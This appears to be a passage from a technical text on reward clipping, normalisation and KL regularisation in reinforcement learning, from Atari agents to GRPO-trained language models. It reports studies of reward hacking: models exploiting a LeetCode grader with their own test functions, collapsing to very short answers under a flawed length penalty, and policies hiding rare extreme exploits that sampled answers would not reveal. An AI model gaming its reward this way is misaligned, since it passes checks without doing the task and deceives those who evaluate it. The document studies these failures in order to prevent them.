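When van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with Pop-Art, the Double DQN agent did at least as well as the clipped version on 32 of the 57 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 per cent and a human player 100 per cent, the median difference was 0.4 percentage points in favour of the Pop-Art agent. The mean difference was 34 points, because it did far better on some games.

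| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped | Unclipped with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 68 | 102 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Chopper Command | 811 | 7,388 | 5,809 | 775 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost at least 100, but both count as 1 after clipping. The unclipped agent learned to hunt ghosts, while the clipped agent valued them no more than pellets. In Bowling, clipping makes knocking down one pin worth as much as knocking down all ten.

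In Centipede, clipping may create a new way to exploit the reward. Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, point out that losing a life in this game triggers a stream of small rewards. After clipping, each of them counts as much as a large reward, so an agent may earn more clipped reward by dying. This could explain why Hessel and colleagues' clipped agent got stuck in a poor policy on Centipede, although neither team tested the explanation.

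In Time Pilot, by contrast, the clipped agent scored more in the long run. The unclipped agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent learned a safer strategy, ignoring the mothership and shooting at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues explain that both agents, with a discount factor of 0.99, took account only of rewards within the next dozen or so seconds.

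In Chopper Command, the unclipped agent scored lower than random play. It was trained on the game's own score, so it failed to learn, and the result doesn't show that the score was a bad objective. Pohlen and colleagues later trained an agent on unclipped rewards, and it scored about 840,000 in the same game. Their agent had other advantages, including recordings of human play, a larger network and 128 processes collecting experience.

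The comparison by van Hasselt and colleagues also doesn't isolate the effect of clipping rewards, because only the agent with clipped rewards clipped its prediction errors.

### One network for 57 games

Differences in reward size cause more trouble when one network learns many games at once, because the games with the largest returns dominate its updates. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained a single network on all 57 games, with and without clipping, in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*. The table shows its median score as a percentage of a human player's, in tests that began with a random number of idle steps.

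| Rewards in training | Without Pop-Art | With Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Unclipped | 0.3% | 107.0% |

The paper's text gives a larger gap between the two Pop-Art agents, with medians of 110 per cent for clipped rewards and 101 per cent for unclipped ones. On either set of figures, Pop-Art made it possible to remove clipping with a modest drop in the median. Without Pop-Art, the unclipped agent learned nothing on at least half of the games.

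Pop-Art also nearly doubled the clipped agent's score. Clipping limits the size of each reward, but some games give rewards far more often than others, so returns still differ greatly between games.

### Squashing functions

A squashing function shrinks large values but keeps them in order. Pohlen and colleagues use

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

Another common choice is the symmetric logarithm, or symlog:

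symlog(z) = sign(z) ln(|z| + 1)

| Value | Clipped | h | symlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.42 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 1 | 10.05 | 4.62 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 40.64 | 6.91 |
| −100 | −1 | −10.05 | −4.62 |

Squashing each reward separately still changes the objective. After symlog, ten rewards of 1 add up to 6.9, more than the 4.6 from a single reward of 100, so the preference reverses, as it does with clipping. But the disaster still has a negative total, since two gains of 1 and a loss of 100 add up to −3.2.

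The details of the function matter too. In a separate experiment on 30 three-dimensional tasks, the multi-task study squashed rewards to between −1 and 1, then multiplied gains by 5 and losses by 0.3 to encourage exploration. A gain of 1 then counts as 3.8 and a loss of 100 as only −0.3, so one small gain outweighs twelve disasters. (The printed formula has a minus sign that would turn losses into gains, presumably a typing error.)

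Pohlen and colleagues squash the estimated values of actions and leave the rewards alone. In their method, called the transformed Bellman operator, the training target for an action is

h(r + γh⁻¹(Q(s′, a′)))

where r is the raw reward and Q(s′, a′) is the squashed value of the best action in the next state. The algorithm first applies the inverse function h⁻¹ to convert this value back to raw units. It then discounts the result, adds the reward and squashes the total. Rewards therefore add up at their original size, and ten rewards of 1 stay worth less than one of 100. The researchers prove that the agent can still learn an optimal policy if every action has a certain outcome.

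The proof doesn't cover random outcomes, because the agent then averages values after squashing them. As with the square root earlier, the agent prefers a certain reward of 4 to an even chance of 0 or 10 (1.28 against 1.21 after squashing). Rare disasters also count for much less. A 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 counts as a loss of 0.41 after squashing, slightly less than the 0.42 for a certain loss of 1, so the agent would take the gamble even though its average loss before squashing is ten times as large.

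When outcomes are random, the proof that repeated updates converge to a single answer requires a discount factor below about 0.02 for this choice of h. Pohlen and colleagues used 0.999, which the proof doesn't cover, and left the question of whether updates converge at that value for future work.

The best agent trained with this method nevertheless beat an average human on 40 of 42 Atari games. In tests on six games, removing the squashing made the agent significantly worse. Replacing it with Pop-Art also gave significantly worse results overall, possibly because the human recordings exposed the agent to very high rewards before Pop-Art's statistics had time to adapt.

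A logarithm compresses large values more strongly, but its inverse grows exponentially, so a small error in a squashed estimate can become huge in raw units. Dann and Thangarajah note that the convergence guarantee no longer applies. They describe an earlier logarithmic method that performed about as well as DQN but also clipped rewards and used a discount factor of 0.96. In Bowling, such a low discount factor makes it better to keep knocking down nine pins than to bowl spares, because the reward for a spare arrives about 100 frames later.

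Spectral DQN splits each reward into parts. The first part covers the first point of the reward, the second covers the next two points, the third covers the next four, and so on. A reward of 6.5 fills the first two parts and 87.5 per cent of the third, so it becomes (1, 1, 0.875). The network predicts a return for each part, then adds them with weights of 1, 2 and 4. The first part is DQN's clipped reward, and the others hold the information that clipping discards.

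Dann and Thangarajah tested Spectral DQN on a version of Pong in which the rewards double with every point the agent scores. Agents using Pop-Art or Pohlen and colleagues' squashing essentially failed, while Spectral DQN learned to beat the computer player comfortably. On six standard Atari games, it clearly outperformed both methods in three, including Bowling, but did worse than squashing in Centipede.

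According to Dann and Thangarajah, squashing values had become the dominant way to train on unclipped Atari rewards by 2021, and Agent57, the leading agent of the time, used it. DreamerV3 trains its networks to predict values compressed with symlog and converts the predictions back before using them. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still clips rewards, training its Atari agents on −1, 0 and 1 but reporting their raw scores.

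### Can a clipped reward be the better proxy?

In Hessel and colleagues' experiments with A2C, clipping did better overall than Pop-Art. They suggest this is partly because counting rewards is a very good heuristic in many Atari games. On this view, clipping is harmless, or even useful, when the clipped reward is the better proxy.

Clipping the version of Pong with doubling rewards turns it into ordinary Pong, which agents are known to learn well. Winning every point is the best policy under both rewards, so the agent loses nothing by training on the simpler one. In Time Pilot, agents learned a better strategy from clipped rewards than from the raw score, given how short-sighted they were.

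Clipping changes how the agent learns, so a higher score after clipping doesn't show that the clipped reward is closer to the intended objective. Hessel and colleagues mention exploration and willingness to take risks as possible reasons for clipping's advantage, beyond its effect on the size of updates. In Chopper Command, the raw score was the right objective, but the unclipped agent couldn't learn from it. In such a game, clipping may help training even though the clipped reward describes the goal less well.

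The Atari researchers could check whether clipping had helped because they treated the game's score as the true reward and measured it separately. An engineer who clips a reward because it seems misspecified doesn't have this check. Suppose two cleaning robots are trained on the clipped reward. One learns to clean carefully and gets a raw reward of 10, and the other learns to break vases and gets 12. The vase-breaker scores higher on the raw reward, and the two tie on the clipped reward. To tell which robot is better, the engineer has to look at what they do or measure the damage separately.

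Before choosing a limit, the engineer can also list the events whose rewards it would change. If most are faults, such as tipping out dirt, clipping reduces the incentive to exploit them. If they include the main goal or a serious accident, clipping makes the reward less accurate. A smoother training curve is not evidence that the agent still pursues the goal or avoids the accident.

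## Normalising rewards within groups when training language models

The normalisers used in games and control keep running statistics throughout training. Language models are more often trained with Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. It computes new statistics for every prompt, but from only a handful of answers, which makes it sensitive to tiny differences in reward.

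*Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, credits GRPO to the 2024 paper DeepSeekMath. The method has four steps:

1. Sample a group of answers to one prompt, often 8 or 16, and score each one.
2. Subtract the group's mean reward from each score.
3. Divide by the group's standard deviation, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
4. Use the result as the advantage for every token of the answer.

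If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.46. The correct answers get an advantage of 1.62 and the wrong ones −0.54. These figures use the n − 1 formula for the standard deviation; code that divides by n gives advantages 7 per cent larger. The group's mean serves as the baseline, so training doesn't require a value network. Many implementations also penalise KL divergence from a reference policy.

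### What the division does to right-or-wrong rewards

Suppose the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p and earns 1 or 0. Without the division, the average update follows ∇p, the direction that raises the success rate fastest. In a large group the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), so the division changes the update to

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇ 2 arcsin(√p)

because the derivative of 2 arcsin(√p) with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, give this short derivation. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, credit the underlying idea to Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*.

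In large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin(√p) over prompts rather than the average success rate. A gain of one percentage point counts five times as much on a prompt that the model solves 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the time as on one that it solves half the time. GRPO can therefore favour a policy with a lower average success rate. For example, a policy that solves each of two prompts 75 per cent of the time has a higher average success rate than a second policy that always solves one prompt and solves the other 48 per cent of the time, but the second policy scores higher on GRPO's objective (2.34 against 2.09).

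Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this objective to the plain success rate. They also point out that the choice doesn't affect the best policy if the model can answer every prompt correctly. It matters when improving on some prompts makes the model worse on others.

The effect is much milder in the small groups that engineers use. In a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation is always between 0.35 and 0.53. Dividing by it therefore changes the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.51, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. Evenly split groups still produce the largest updates. If right and wrong answers differ equally in both groups, a group with one correct answer in eight produces an update 66 per cent as large as that of an evenly split group. Without the division, the figure is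 44 per cent.

Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, to estimate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. By their estimate, extremely easy or hard problems contribute 13.9 per cent of the objective's gradient without the division and 24.7 per cent with it.

### Removing the division, and the remaining bias

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this reweighting a difficulty bias. Its variant of GRPO, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO also divides by answer length, which gives short correct answers larger updates than long ones, and Dr. GRPO drops this division too.

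Dividing by the group's standard deviation may be worth keeping. Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, show that it acts as an adaptive step size and prove that it speeds up convergence under mild conditions. In their experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, however, the normalisation schemes were statistically indistinguishable. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts and found that GRPO improved the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. When right-or-wrong rewards are accurate, choosing whether to divide is therefore mostly a choice about which prompts to prioritise.

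*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a bias that occurs whether or not rewards are divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. For a prompt with a success rate of 0.1, the average success rate in such groups of eight is 0.176, because the many groups with no correct answer are excluded. The baseline is therefore too high and the advantages are too low on average. On easy prompts, the baseline is too low and the advantages are too high.

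The title overstates the problem. The error averages zero over all groups, including those that produce no update, as the paper acknowledges. Bay and Yearick show that the mean-centred advantage equals a standard unbiased one multiplied by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size, and the learning rate can absorb this constant. Yang, Chen and colleagues propose giving hard prompts more weight, which improved results on five mathematical benchmarks. The gain could come from the extra weight itself, even if the original estimate had no meaningful bias.

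### Small differences produce full-sized updates

Dividing by the standard deviation has a much larger effect when rewards can differ by small amounts. Suppose one answer in a group of eight scores d higher than the other seven, which all score the same. The higher answer is 7d/8 above the mean, and the sample standard deviation is d/√8. Dividing cancels d, so the higher answer gets an advantage of 7/√8 ≈ 2.47 and the others get −0.35, however small d is.

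| Gap between the best answer and the rest | With the division | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 and −0.35 | 0.875 and −0.125 |
| 0.01 | 2.47 and −0.35 | 0.00875 and −0.00125 |

The constant added to the standard deviation gives little protection. If it is 0.0001, a gap of 0.01 still produces an advantage of 2.41.

The same arithmetic reinforces the cleaning robot's smaller fault as strongly as its larger one. Once the robot nearly always cleans carefully, a group of eight attempts might contain seven rewards of 10 and one of 12 for breaking a vase. Breaking the vase gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as if the robot had instead tipped out the dirt for a reward of 100. Dividing by the group's spread limits the effect of an extreme reward, but it magnifies a slight error in the reward once the policy behaves much the same way in every attempt.

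Dividing by the group's standard deviation also amplifies noise. If eight answers are equally good and a reward model scores them slightly differently by chance, GRPO still pushes the model towards the ones that happened to score higher. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of the normalised update that is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of answers scored by a noisy reward model, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards.

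Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, tested the effect with a deliberately flawed reward. Each answer earned 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, minus a length penalty of up to 0.3. A correct answer therefore always scored higher than a wrong one. But when all the answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and the shortest gets a large positive advantage. In a typical all-wrong group, the advantages reach about ±1.4 with the division and only ±0.12 without it.

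The table shows the share of held-out problems solved after 40 training steps.

| Training | GSM8K, 1.5B model | MATH, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 72% | about 52% |
| GRPO | 8.0% | 0% |
| GRPO, ignoring all-wrong and all-right groups | 75.4% | 64.7% |
| GRPO without the division | 71.8% | 67.5% |

The collapsed models gave answers of only a few tokens. The flaw was destructive because answers that short leave out the solution. Reducing the maximum penalty to 0.1 didn't help, and the 1.5B model then solved 5.5 per cent. But a reward that favoured long wrong answers, and another that favoured well-formatted ones, caused no collapse in single runs. The two GSM8K figures for GRPO with the division are averages of four runs, and the other results after training come from one run each.

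Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found the same problem in agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. The agent earned 10 for completing a task. At each step it also predicted its next observation and earned 0.1 times the change in its accuracy. These small rewards cancel over an episode, much as they do in potential-based shaping, so they can change the episode's total reward by at most 0.1. The shaping theorem doesn't apply, because the potential depends on the agent's own predictions. The cancellation didn't prevent the problem in practice either, because this version of GRPO normalised the rewards of individual steps.

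Every run that kept both the prediction reward and the division collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents learned to predict their observations perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Reducing the prediction reward's coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 left the success rate at 1 per cent or less, because the division cancels the coefficient when rewards within a group differ mainly in the prediction term. Giving a distrusted reward term a small weight therefore may not limit its influence. Removing only the division restored performance to the level reached without the prediction reward.

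### Scaling by the whole batch

Another option is to subtract each group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If that standard deviation is 0.5 and one response in a group of eight scores 1 higher than the other seven, which are tied, its advantage is 1.75. If it scores only 0.01 higher, its advantage is 0.0175, so the smaller difference stays small.

Li, Jiang and colleagues compared group scaling with batch scaling in models that recommend films, books and music. They trained the models on Reddit requests, which usually had replies from several people. In one version, the reward for a title was the fraction of those people who had suggested it. With group scaling, a title suggested by one person in 40 can get the same advantage as a title suggested by all 40, if no other answer in its group earns a reward. One run with this reward and group scaling diverged, and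 its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Batch scaling avoided this. But once the researchers controlled the length of the recommendation lists, training with group scaling was stable, and it gave better results than batch scaling on a 2-billion-parameter model.

They also compared group and batch scaling with rewards of 0 or 1, in ten combinations of model and dataset. Group scaling had higher recall in six and batch scaling in four, and the difference was never more than about 1.2 percentage points. Batch scaling therefore loses little recall on average when rewards are reliable, and it is the safer choice when small differences in reward may be errors.

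### Rare exploits of a grader

When a wrong answer fools a right-or-wrong grader, it earns the same reward as a real success, and GRPO reinforces it just as strongly. How strongly depends on the rest of the group. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, give the advantage of an undetected exploit as

√((K − 1)(K − k)/(Kk))

where K is the size of the group and k is the number of answers that pass. In a group of 16, an exploit that is the only answer to pass gets 3.75, but one of eight passing answers gets 0.97. Without the division the two advantages would be 0.94 and 0.5. The division therefore doubles the relative weight of an exploit on a prompt that the model can't otherwise solve.

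Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether these rare exploits matter in training. They used LeetCode programming problems and a grader that the model could fool by supplying its own test function. They started with a model that hacked in 24 per cent of its answers. They limited their checks against the real tests to a third of the passing answers, and penalised any hack they caught. When they checked the groups with the fewest passes first, hacking fell to almost zero within about ten steps in all three runs, compared with 36 to 52 per cent late in training when they checked groups in random order.

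This supports the view that exploits with few competitors drive the learning. The comparison varied the audits and not the division, so we can only infer that the division itself makes a model learn grader exploits faster. Yu and Wang tested the division directly, but with small extra rewards instead of a grader that accepts wrong answers.

The LeetCode experiment also shows why giving a caught hack the reward for failure may not be enough. If every passing answer in a group is a hack, and each one's reward falls from 3.5 to the 0.5 given for an ordinary failure, all the answers get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. The researchers gave caught hacks −2.5, which exactly reverses the original advantages. In one run a penalty of −0.25 also worked, because the division magnifies small penalties as well as small rewards.

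If the grader's scores have no upper limit, an exploit can also cause training to discourage answers that don't exploit the grader. Suppose an exploit scores 10, a correct answer scores 1 and six wrong answers score 0. The mean is 1.375, so the correct answer gets a normalised advantage of −0.11 and becomes less likely. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) addresses this by assessing each answer in two ways and giving less influence to scores that the two assessments don't support. On medical questions, this improved answer quality, according to an independent judge.

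### Groups in which every answer scores the same

If rewards are right-or-wrong and each answer is correct with probability p, all G answers in a group earn the same reward with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. A group like this produces no update. Bay and Yearick put the rate of such groups on Big-Math at 44 per cent for groups of eight.

A variant of GRPO called DAPO discards these groups and samples more prompts to replace them. The filter has to check whether the answers are correct, because an extra reward, such as a length penalty, can give different total rewards to answers that are all wrong. Yu ran DAPO's official training code with the length penalty and changed only whether the filter used correctness or total reward. The model solved 76.3 per cent of problems with correctness and 16.0 per cent with total reward.

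Groups in which every answer is right become more common as models improve. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two models only on problems that the models had already solved in all eight attempts. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| GRPO with two deliberately wrong answers per group | 31.5 | 41.2 |
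| GRPO with an extra reward for diverse reasoning | 28.0 | 35.1 |

The deliberately wrong answers gave the model real mistakes to avoid. The diversity reward also broke the ties but left both models slightly worse than before training. When every answer is correct, the advantages depend only on this kind of tiebreaker, so any fault in it gets full weight.

Ties can also preserve a hack. If all eight answers exploit the same flaw in the grader, they all get full reward, so their normalised rewards are zero and GRPO does not use them to steer the model away from the hack.

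### Combining several rewards

Engineers often want a language model's answers to be short or well formatted as well as correct. The simplest approach is to add the rewards and normalise the total, but this loses information. Suppose a group has two answers, each scored on two rewards that can be 0 or 1. If one answer scores 0 on both, the other gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both.

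*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward within the group before adding them, then normalises the totals across the batch. Before the batch step, an answer that earns both rewards gets 1.41 and one that earns only one gets 0.71. The table shows results, averaged over five runs, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to call software tools.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
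|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Another possible reason is that the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the format reward had little influence unless the division amplified it. The same kind of amplification ruined Yu's models, but it may have been useful here because the small reward was for something the designers wanted.

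GDPO didn't stop a model from improving on an easier reward at the expense of a harder one. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Before training, the model solved 55.4 per cent of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and 85.6 per cent of its answers exceeded the limit. GRPO cut overlong answers to 2.1 per cent, but accuracy fell to 50.2 per cent. With GDPO, overlong answers fell to 0.2 per cent and accuracy to 53.1 per cent. Reducing the weight of the length reward by a quarter or a half had little effect on length.

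Giving the length reward only for correct answers helped more. Accuracy rose to 57.7 per cent with GDPO and 53.3 per cent with GRPO, although more answers exceeded the length limit (12.3 and 29.2 per cent respectively).

*Multi-Reward Hacking* reports a more extreme case of the same problem. Models trained on the sum of a correctness reward and a brevity reward learned to give only a guess. Normalising each reward separately did not prevent this. The paper also proves, for a simplified model of training, that any rule treating the two rewards alike leads the policy to favour the one it can earn more reliably.

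The paper's remedy also rewards brevity only when the answer is correct, so a short wrong answer receives nothing. When the two rewards are simply added, such an answer receives 1, the same as a long correct one. With Qwen3-4B, this condition on the brevity reward raised the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts from 22.0 to 58.1 per cent, and answers were still 44 per cent shorter than with the correctness reward alone.

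## Penalising distance from a trusted policy

Regularising leaves the rewards alone and penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, which for a language model is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty, the objective is

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual setup for language models. The reward model scores the finished reply, and each token adds a penalty of β times the difference between its log-probabilities under the trained policy and the reference policy.

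When the policy makes a single choice, this objective has an exact solution:

π*(a) = π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where r(a) is the proxy reward for output a, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check it, solve this equation for r(a) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is smallest when π equals π*.

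*GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) shows that the relative probability of two outputs under π* depends only on their relative probability under the reference policy and the difference in their proxy rewards. If the reference policy produces a good and a bad output equally often and the proxy scores the bad one higher, the trained policy will produce the bad one more often at every value of β.

### The cleaning robot under a KL penalty

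The table applies the exact solution to the cleaning robot.

| β | Chance of tipping out dirt | Mean proxy reward | Intended value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1.0% | 9.28 | 6.33 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 10.79 | 6.27 | 0.009 |
| 50 | 5.9% | 14.11 | 5.96 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 49.2% | 53.80 | 1.05 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 98.9% | 99.00 | −4.87 | 4.49 |

With β = 10, the robot tips out its dirt almost every time because the penalty is too small to prevent it. A policy that always tips is ln(1/0.01) = 4.6 nats from the reference, so its penalty is 46 points. Tipping earns 90 points more than careful cleaning.

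With β = 50, the robot tips about one time in seventeen, and its intended value is still below the reference policy's. A larger β brings the robot's behaviour closer to the reference policy, but even the best choice, a β of about 1,300, raises the intended value only 0.0003 above the reference policy's.

The penalty is much more useful if the engineer first removes the tipping option. The reference policy, rescaled to the three remaining options, then has an intended value of 6.44. With β = 6 the value rises to 7.23, mainly because the robot chooses to do nothing less often. With β = 1 it falls to 4.40, because the robot breaks vases most of the time. A moderate penalty therefore lets the robot benefit from the accurate parts of the proxy while limiting how much it exploits the proxy's faults, but the best β depends on those faults, which the engineer may not know about.

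### The rise and fall of the true score

Language models show the same pattern. The classic measurements, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), used models from the GPT-3 series. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the quantity needed, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced people and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score, which the training algorithm never used.

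The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

gain in gold score = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. By this formula, the whole gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL at which it peaks. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion.

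Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy earned a higher proxy score at a given KL but no measurably higher gold score. The penalised runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL and settled at an earlier point on it, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. The researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings. PPO also limits the size of each policy update, which slowed the growth of KL even without a penalty.

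If a penalty works like early stopping, the engineer still has to decide where to stop. A KL value from another project is a poor guide, because training methods differ in how much KL they use. Best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, needed far less KL than reinforcement learning both to improve the gold score and to damage it. The problem also occurs in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

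More recent work relates the useful amount of KL to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, σ the standard deviation of the true reward, and p the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget can't raise this limit and only gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy. If p is 1, a thousand comparisons support a budget of about 7.6 nats and a million support about 14.5, so even a thousandfold increase in data doesn't double the budget.

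Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in performance. But p is hard to measure, so an engineer can't calculate a budget directly from the formula. The proof also assumes that true rewards are independent and normally distributed.

### When extreme errors make the penalty almost free

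A KL penalty discourages a policy from often producing outputs that are rare under the trusted policy, but the size of the penalty doesn't depend on how much reward each output earns. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when this matters, treating the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. The error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows. A normal distribution has a light tail.

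Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of a proxy reward above t is 1/t², so one output in a trillion scores above a million. A policy that moves a probability of 0.001 onto those outputs has a KL divergence of

0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.02 nats

and its mean reward rises by at least 1,000. If the chance of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ instead, the same move costs about 1,000 nats.

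In the heavy-tailed case, the policy can get the same gain with an even smaller KL divergence. If it moves a probability of one in a million onto outputs that score above a billion, its mean reward still rises by at least 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00003 nats. The policy behaves like the reference policy on all but one output in a million, so people who sample its answers probably won't notice any difference.

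Kwa and colleagues prove in general that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail and a finite mean under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true value has a light tail, its mean under these policies ends up no higher than under the reference policy. The proof for language models requires the reward to depend only on the finished text, but it doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value.

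If the reward distribution has light tails, a small KL divergence from the trusted policy allows only a small change in mean reward. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty so that the policy optimises the proxy harder raises the true value without limit.

The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to find them when engineers adjust β to hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. The policy can then earn more reward by making its rare hacks more extreme, while the quality of its ordinary answers declines. Capping the reward removes the heavy tail.

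The researchers also examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would be 13.35 nats from the Llama model but would gain less than 0.03 in mean reward. A stronger search might still find a sequence that exploits the reward model more, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

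Light-tailed errors are reassuring only if they are also independent of quality, and they probably aren't. Kwa and colleagues point out that if the errors were both light-tailed and independent, the gold scores measured by Gao and colleagues should not have fallen. Kwa and colleagues also give an example in which errors are normally distributed but occur only on answers of middling quality. The answers with the highest proxy scores are then almost all middling, however hard the policy is optimised. A KL penalty also failed to stop the cleaning robot tipping, even though its rewards never exceed 100 and so have no heavy tail.

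### Penalising the situations a policy reaches

Laidlaw and colleagues derived a different penalty from their definition of reward hacking, in which the proxy has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward under the reference policy. Where the reference policy never goes, the two rewards can differ by any amount. For any policy that visits only states and actions the reference policy sometimes visits, they prove that

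true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the reference policy and measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², compares how often the trained and reference policies visit each state and action. It equals the trained policy's frequency divided by the reference policy's, minus 1, averaged over the states and actions the trained policy visits.

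The bound suggests maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). A proxy with a weaker correlation therefore needs a stronger penalty. If training makes the right-hand side of the bound positive, the true reward must have improved.

The proxy gain can never exceed √χ², so the right-hand side is positive only if the policy achieves nearly all the proxy gain possible at that distance. The required share is 87 per cent when r is 0.5 and 99.98 per cent when r is 0.02.

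The cleaning robot's correlation is only 0.02, yet the χ² penalty works slightly better for it than any KL penalty. With λ set by the formula, the robot is never idle, tips out its dirt 11 per cent of the time, and has an intended value of 6.42, just above the reference policy's 6.33. The χ² penalty penalises large departures from the reference policy much more heavily than KL does. A robot that always tips out its dirt does so 100 times as often as the reference policy, which gives a KL divergence of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 but a χ² of 99.

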